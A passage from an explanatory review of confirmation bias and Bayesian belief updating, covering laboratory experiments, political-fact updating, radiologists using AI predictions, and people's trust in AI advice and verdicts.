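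The confidence-dependent bias even improved choices when confidence was an unusually good guide to accuracy. Rollwage and Fleming measured how good a guide it was with a ratio that equals 1 when confidence separates right from wrong choices as well as the evidence behind those choices allows. The biased decision-maker did better than the unbiased one when the ratio was above 1 and worse when it was below 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information that the choice did not use, as when someone realises just after answering that she misread a gauge.

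This gives the biased decision-maker an advantage unrelated to bias, because she uses the extra information to decide how much to trust the next piece of evidence, while the unbiased one never uses it. Someone who added the extra information to her log-odds in the ordinary way would do at least as well as either. The bias can therefore compensate for leaving information out, but it can't do better than Bayes' rule applied to everything a person knows.

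The simulation also counted only correct choices, so being overconfident did not lower the score of a decision-maker who chose correctly. And people may not meet the condition. In the first of the 2023 experiments, the average ratio was 0.87 when the first display was clearer and 0.71 when the second was clearer, both in the range where the bias does harm.

### Settling on one explanation

Some of Qiao's participants relied only on the cart that best fitted the ball. The same habit can make people too confident in what they already believe. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure of a leak and her inspector is right 90% of the time. But half of the firm's forms have the "leaking" and "sound" boxes printed the wrong way round, and she can't tell which form he used. His tick carries no information, so she should stay 80% sure.

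If he ticks "leaking", the normal form is the better explanation, because it would produce that tick 74% of the time and the misprinted form only 26%. If she then assumes that the form is normal, her confidence in a leak rises to 97%. If he ticks "sound", the misprinted form is the better explanation, so she assumes that he meant "leaking" and her confidence also rises to 97%. In both cases she uses her prior belief twice, first to decide which form he used and then to update on his answer, which is what Lord, Ross and Lepper objected to.

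*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025) tested how often people settle on one explanation. Participants judged which of two equally likely states was true, using a signal that could have come from either of two processes. The researchers told them what each process implied about the state, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each process. A third of the answers relied only on the process that best fitted the signal, and 12% relied only on the one that fitted worst, probably by mistake in many cases. Only 8% followed Bayes' rule.

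Another 18% averaged the two implications, weighted by the processes' initial probabilities, and ignored what the signal revealed about which process was operating. This rule can have the opposite effect. The engineer would average 97% and 31% and lower his estimate to 64%, whichever box he ticked.

Some people gave answers for both possible signals. In half of these pairs, both answers were above the prior or both were below it, which violates Bayes' rule. Aina and Schneider point out that this resembles confirmation bias, although participants had no stake in the answer and no prior opinion. Qiao's participants were much more likely to average, but they had to work out for themselves what each cart implied. In a further study by Aina and Schneider, the best-fitting process alone accounted for 44% of answers, whether or not participants knew how likely each process was initially.

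### Choosing what to look at

Outside the laboratory, people often choose which evidence they see, whereas all these accounts assume that people see the same evidence and treat it differently. Suppose a file holds five reports of "leaking" and five of "sound", all 70% reliable. An engineer starts out 80% confident of one answer, reads all five reports that support it but only three that contradict it, and weighs each correctly, which leaves her 96% confident. A researcher who assumed that she had read the whole file would conclude that she gave contrary reports only 60% of their proper weight.

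In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), 28 people judged which of two patches contained more dots and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look at either patch, one at a time, before choosing again. They spent longer on the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident, although the task requires comparing the two. Those who looked longer at the chosen patch were less likely to change their minds.

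A second experiment with 18 people added a condition in which the experimenters controlled how long each patch was visible, sometimes showing one for three times as long as the other. In that condition, viewing time had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds. In a model where 1 means that looking at a patch gives it no advantage, the estimate was 0.81 when people controlled their viewing and 0.98 when they didn't.

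Kaanders and colleagues conclude that evidence affects later choices more when people have sought it out. But people may also look longer at whatever they already intend to choose. The researchers doubt this because longer looking should then go with higher confidence in the second choice, and they say it did so only in the first experiment. However, their reported results show a positive relation in both experiments. Looking longer at the chosen patch is also not quite the same as searching for supporting evidence, since the longer look could have revealed that the patch had fewer dots.

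Unequal viewing of this kind can't explain the results of Talluri, Rollwage, Park and their colleagues, because the experimenters controlled what appeared on the screen and for how long.

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing sources close to one's own view can be the best strategy. They use the mathematics of quantum probability, in which the order of observations can affect the conclusion, but don't assume that the brain is a quantum device. In their model, as the prior grows stronger, the source that minimises the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis leans further towards the favoured one.

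Ordinary probability gives a simpler example of the same idea. The alarmist inspector from the first section says "leaking" for 95% of leaking pumps and 55% of sound ones. Suppose an engineer who is 80% sure of a leak is deciding whether to repair the pump. The even-handed inspector can't help her, because even if he says "sound", she should still think a leak is 63% likely. She will be wrong 20% of the time with or without him. If the alarmist says "sound", the probability of a leak falls to 31%, which changes her decision, so consulting him reduces her errors to 15%. The source that tends to share her view is more useful because its rare disagreement is stronger evidence. But she gains nothing unless she gives that disagreement its full weight, so this argument for choosing agreeable sources is also an argument against discounting contrary evidence.

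Brody and colleagues also claim two larger advantages, that the chance of error falls exponentially as reports accumulate and that the decision-maker has to remember only the latest result. But errors also fall exponentially with any informative source whose reports are independent, and the fixed source in their comparison was very weak. With the values in their main example, ten reports leave a 5% chance of error if she chooses sources their way, and 11% if she always uses the neutral source. The saving in memory is also small, since an ordinary Bayesian has to remember only one number, her current probability. Brody and colleagues assume that no source is deliberately deceptive, and they tested none of this on people.

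### Predictions for the same four reports

Some of these accounts have predicted new results. Ba and colleagues registered their experiments in advance, and Aina and Schneider confirmed a prediction that theorists had already published. Augenblick and colleagues applied their theory to basketball and market prices as well as cards, and Park and colleagues extended selective weighting to a new task and to cues that people had not chosen. Kopp, by contrast, fitted his model to answers he had collected in 1988. Pilgrim and colleagues' theory that people forget the links between claims and sources has so far been used only to reinterpret older experiments. The arguments that the bias is useful rest on simulations and mathematics.

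A successful prediction doesn't show that only one process is involved. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) estimated many biases together from people's whole distributions of belief. Overinference and preference-based biases then appeared less common than they otherwise would, and the most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the expectation that a streak will continue.

The accounts differ most in their predictions when strong evidence contradicts the prior belief. The table gives the engineer's answers under each account when she starts at 80%, using the strengths assumed in the examples above. These answers illustrate how the accounts differ and don't estimate how large the errors are in real people.

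| Account | "Leaking", 90% reliable | "Leaking", 55% reliable | "Sound", 90% reliable | "Sound", 55% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 97% | 83% | 31% | 77% |
| Imprecise calculation, pulled towards 50% | 85% | 75% | 36% | 70% |
| Discounted prior (d = 0.6) | 95% | 74% | 20% | 65% |
| Partial neglect of reliability | 94% | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Partial neglect of reliability and number of reports | 98% | 92% | 20% | 59% |
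| Incomplete trust | 95% | 82% | 47% | 77% |
| Selective weighting that depends on confidence | 99% | 85% | 62% | 79% |
| One explanation chosen, form possibly misprinted (correct answer always 80%) | 97% | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| Unequal gathering, when the experimenter supplies the report | 97% | 83% | 31% | 77% |

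## Do the departures appear with political facts, medical images and AI advice?

In the experiments described so far, most people judged urns, cards or moving dots, and an experimenter often told them their prior. Voters and doctors have their own beliefs, based on things an experimenter hasn't seen. To compare them with Bayes' rule, researchers have to measure what they already believe, then give them evidence of known strength.

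### Political facts

*Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) tested how 990 Americans online updated their beliefs about political facts. Each person judged two statements, for example that the median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under President Obama. They first estimated how likely the statement was to be true. A computer then sent them four messages, one at a time, saying "true" or "false", and each message had a 75% chance of being right. People gave a new estimate after every message. They could see their last estimate and the earlier messages on the screen, and they had only 20 seconds a round, which left little time to look up the facts.

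The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. After a participant gave the probability that a statement was true, the computer drew a random number from 0 to 100. If the number was higher than her answer, her chance of winning ten cents equaled the number drawn, as a percentage. If it was lower, she won ten cents only when the statement was true. Someone who believes 70% but answers 50% has a lower chance of winning whenever the draw falls between the two. A draw of 60, for example, gives her a 60% chance, when an honest answer would have given her 70% by her own estimate.

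Hill therefore had each person's prior, the likelihood ratio of each message (3 to 1) and each posterior. In Grether's equation, people gave the messages a weight of 0.73, which Hill describes as learning 73% as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They gave their previous belief a weight (d) of 0.61.

He then separated messages that matched a person's first estimate from those that contradicted it. People gave supporting messages a weight of 1.06 and contrary ones a weight of 0.59, where 1 is correct. So the bias seems to come from underweighting contrary evidence. The weight on supporting messages wasn't statistically distinguishable from 1, but the margin of error allows a value of about 1.25. People may therefore also have exaggerated evidence on their own side.

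People also gave their previous belief too little weight (0.52 when the message supported their first estimate and 0.60 when it didn't), so their new belief could still be wrong even when they gave supporting evidence the correct weight. The table shows the answers these weights imply for someone who still holds her original view.

| Belief before the message | After support: Bayes' rule | After support: Hill's weights | After contradiction: Bayes' rule | After contradiction: Hill's weights |
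|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 80% | 33% | 40% |
| 80% | 92% | 87% | 57% | 55% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 75% |

Supporting messages leave her less confident than she should be at all three priors, and when her prior is 95%, they slightly lower her confidence. Contrary messages move her too little when her prior is 60% but too far when it is 95%, because base-rate neglect then outweighs her reluctance to accept them. Most of Hill's participants were probably closer to the top row, since the average first estimates for the six political statements ranged from 57% to 75%.

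Slips in entering estimates lower the estimated d and could have widened the gap between 1.06 and 0.59, as they could have in Charness and Dave's experiment. If the typical prior is 80%, underestimating d by 0.19 would produce the whole gap. Hill checked one source of error by simulating people who follow Bayes' rule exactly but round their answers to the nearest 5%. These simulated people appeared to give the messages a weight of 0.77 and their priors a weight of 0.82. The real participants' weights, for political and other statements together, were 0.70 and 0.62, so rounding could account for a good part of the apparent caution. Hill reports only overall weights for the simulation, so it is unclear how much rounding contributes to the gap between supporting and contrary messages.

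All the messages were also equally reliable. A weight of about 0.82 on every message, plus a constant shift of 0.26 in log-odds towards the first estimate, would fit the results just as well. People may therefore have stuck to their first estimate without misjudging the messages.

People also varied widely around the averages. In about a quarter of the runs on political statements, the person never changed her answer. Hill estimated a separate weight for each of 911 people, and 37% had a weight of 1 or more.

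### Is politics special?

Hill's participants also judged whether they had scored in the top half on a short intelligence quiz. In a second experiment, 395 people judged one political statement and one about the length of a winter day in Qatar.

| Statement | Weight on supporting messages | Weight on contrary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Political, first experiment | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| Own quiz score | 0.75 | 0.53 |
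| Political, second experiment | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Length of a day in Qatar | 1.07 | 0.76 |

The bias was somewhat larger for politics, but the differences between topics weren't statistically significant. People favoured messages that matched their first guess even on questions few are likely to care about, such as how long the sun is up in Qatar. This fits the evidence from urn experiments that holding a belief is enough to produce the bias, or at least the appearance of one.

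Democrats and Republicans were no more biased than the whole sample once Hill took account of their first estimates. Strong ideology may matter more than party membership, since moderates with a party preference gave contrary messages a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.54 for liberals and 0.47 for conservatives.

Republicans and Democrats moved closer together even though they underweighted contrary evidence. At first, Republicans thought it 63% likely on average that incomes had fallen by more than 4% under Obama, and Democrats thought it 50% likely. After four messages, the averages were 74% and 70%. Someone who gives contrary evidence half its proper weight still moves towards it, so people who see the same messages tend to converge, but more slowly than they should.

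### Radiologists with an AI prediction

A doctor's prior is harder to measure than a voter's, because much of it comes from what she sees in an image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays of past patients and gave the probability that each of several conditions was present. For some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an AI system, or both. The AI system, CheXpert, is an image classifier published in 2019 that gives a probability for each condition from the X-ray alone.

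Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with the specialists.

To build the Bayesian benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues had 68 of the radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI. One group waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the first. The unaided reading measured what a doctor already knew. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the doctor's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. The model's prediction is the benchmark, the probability a doctor should reach if she combines the two sources correctly. The difference in log-odds between the benchmark and her unaided answer is the information the AI adds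 to her own.

Unlike an urn task, this method depends on the assumption that the doctor's unaided probabilities for the patient's various conditions capture everything in the X-ray that affected both her judgement and the AI's. If they don't, the benchmark would incorrectly measure how much the AI adds.

The version of Grether's equation that best fitted the doctors' answers had a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the doctor's own information. It assumed that doctors treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen. Versions that assumed doctors allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own fitted much worse.

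### Why overlapping evidence can mislead

Treating overlapping evidence as independent can reverse its direction as well as exaggerate its strength. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a doctor reading an X-ray estimates a 40% chance of it, and an AI's estimate is 30%. Suppose also that specialists find the condition in 25% of cases with this pair of estimates. If the doctor treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she would raise her own, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. But she has already counted the suspicious shadow that both estimates reflect. The AI's lower figure is evidence that the shadow is less worrying than she thought, so she should lower her estimate to 25%.

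But 30% is three times the usual rate. If she treats the AI's 30% as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3.9, and her estimate rises from 40% to 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to 50%. Giving the AI little weight makes her error smaller, but her estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

The doctors' answers show this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the doctors' own estimates averaged higher with the AI than without it, although they should have been lower according to the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues sorted all the readings by what would happen if a doctor treated the AI as independent.

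| Step implied by treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Effect of showing the AI on distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, but larger than it should be | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

These effects cancel out, so showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they did move towards its predictions. Showing them clinical history did improve their accuracy.

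Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain why the AI made some readings worse, so the researchers also needed the second error. A doctor who adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough may miss some chances to correct a mistake, but when the AI's prediction does change her decision, the change is for the better.

The study is relevant to supporting evidence mainly because of this overlap. If the AI agrees with a doctor because both noticed the same shadow, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as with the two colleagues who reported the same puddle. Agarwal and colleagues didn't separately estimate how much weight radiologists gave to predictions that agreed with their own reading and to those that disagreed, so they can't say whether radiologists favour an AI that confirms their reading.

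They cite two later studies that examined which doctors benefit from AI advice. A doctor's experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict whether the advice helps, but doctors who are better at judging their own accuracy gain more from it.

### Advice about a stranger's age

A follow-up with ordinary participants, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), did compare agreement with disagreement. (A "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the evidence.) The researchers showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to have been over 21. Participants then received an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after.

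The table compares participants' average answers with the answers Bayes' rule gives, using the AI's actual hit and false-alarm rates and assuming that its errors are unrelated to the participants'. The second and fourth rows use the midpoints of ranges the researchers report, and the third uses their estimate of where people stopped responding to agreement.

| First answer (chance of over 21) | AI's advice | Bayes' rule if the AI is independent | Average second answer |
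|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 70% | Over 21 | 87% | about 70% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People who already leaned clearly towards the AI's answer hardly changed their estimates when it agreed with them. When the AI's answer was "Over 21", average changes were close to zero for participants whose initial estimates were above 62%. Some restraint was right, because the AI was judging the same photograph and might have relied on the same features. But it was considerably more accurate than the participants, so its agreement should usually have made them more confident.

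The largest moves came when the AI contradicted people who seemed nearly certain, which is the opposite of what Hill found. This looks like a strong bias against one's own opinion, but there are more modest explanations. People left 79% of their answers unchanged and the average move was 7 points, so the answers that did change moved by about 33 points on average. An average of 32% could therefore combine many people who ignored the AI with a few who moved far toward its answer. The near-certain first answers were also too confident, given that participants were wrong 38% of the time. A participant who clicked 2% may have been much less sure than that, and the AI's disagreement may have prompted her to admit it.

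The wording of the advice probably mattered too. "More likely Over 21" can be read as a claim that the probability is above 50%. Someone at 70% already agrees with that claim and has no reason to change their estimate, while someone at 2% would have to raise theirs a lot to accept it. Kovach and colleagues found that a rule in which people who disagree move about halfway to 50% and people who agree don't move fits the averages better than Grether's equation does. Hill's messages, by contrast, said that a statement was true and came with a reminder that they were right three times in four, which gave people who already agreed a reason to become more confident.

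### Stated accuracy and agreement

Hill told all his participants how reliable the messages were, so they had no need to judge the source by whether it agreed with them. Kovach and colleagues told only half their participants about the AI's accuracy, including how often it was right for people over and under 21. Both halves responded to the advice in much the same way, and at the end their average estimates of the AI's accuracy were 68% and 67%.

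Participants went straight from one face to the next, so those who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy could judge it by little except whether it agreed with them. Judging the AI by agreement is the expectation-based updating described earlier, and it can mislead people who overrate their own accuracy. If a participant is right 62% of the time, the AI is right 76% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on only 56% of faces. A participant who trusts her own judgments would conclude that the AI is poor. People who had been told the AI's true accuracy may have discounted that figure for the same reason, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

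Disagreeing with the AI about one face didn't clearly reduce participants' trust in it on the next. Kovach and colleagues looked at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's strong belief and she barely changed her mind, as if she thought the AI had made a mistake. Participants then tended to respond somewhat less to its advice on the next face, but this effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other differences.

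### Learning an AI's accuracy from its results

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied outcome-based updating, in which people learn a source's reliability by checking its answers. In the experiment, 240 people did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten problems. On each one, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

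How far one result should change that estimate depends on how firmly a person holds it. The researchers measured this by asking people in advance what their estimate would be after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone's replies imply that she holds her estimate of 70% as firmly as if she had seen the AI give seven right answers and three wrong ones. Her estimate should then rise to 8 out of 11, or 73%, after another right answer, and fall to 7 out of 11, or 64%, after a wrong one.

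On average, people moved in the correct direction but only 0.52 times as far as this benchmark. In the example, that means going to 71% or 67%. The benchmark comes from people's own forecasts of how they would react, so they changed their minds less than they had said they would. However, errors in measuring firmness would also pull the estimate below 1, even if everyone followed Bayes' rule. Many people's forecasts were unusable, and the 0.52 figure uses fewer than half of the trials, though less strict exclusion rules gave similar results.

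Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. People who ended a task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational updating because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and a user who thinks a system good at one thing is probably good at others should carry over some of their opinion. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely the assistant's abilities are actually related, and the researchers chose them to be very different in this experiment.

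A 10-point rise in people's opinion of the AI increased their odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in their confidence in themselves reduced those odds by about 14%. But participants saw the correct answer every time, so the study can't show whether, without that feedback, they would have trusted the AI more for agreeing with them.

### AI verdicts that match people's politics

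Liu and Moore (2025) looked at agreement directly in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, which reports three studies with 804 participants in total. In one story, an AI system found that a loan manager had rejected an unusually large share of mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge had ruled unusually often against companies in pollution cases. The first verdict appeals more to liberals and the second more to conservatives. Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair.

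All three ratings depended partly on whether the verdict suited the participant's political views, even after Liu and Moore controlled for general attitudes to AI. So people find an AI more credible when it agrees with them, as they do with human researchers.

We can't tell from the ratings whether this trust is excessive, because there is no Bayesian benchmark to compare them with. Someone who believes prejudice against same-sex couples is common may reasonably think the AI is more likely to have found a real case. The ratings also depend on values, since a participant could accept that a judge often rules against polluters and still see nothing to investigate.

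### People who judge AI output

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes systematic error by human judges among its research problems. Its *Cognitive Science* explains that developers train AI models on people's judgements of their output, so biases in those judgements can enter the training. The problem is harder when the model knows more than the judge, who then can't simply check the answer. AISI also asks whether judges who have AI assistance ignore it or follow it slavishly. The radiologists did something in between, moving towards the AI's assessment but giving it too little weight and overlooking how much its evidence overlapped with their own. Kovach and colleagues' results suggest that telling judges how accurate an assistant is may not be enough to correct such errors. But participants in these experiments judged one yes-or-no question at a time, and researchers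 could compare their judgements with a correct answer or an expert verdict. Nobody has yet measured, against a Bayesian benchmark, how much extra credit judges give a long answer or a piece of code for reaching the conclusion they expected.
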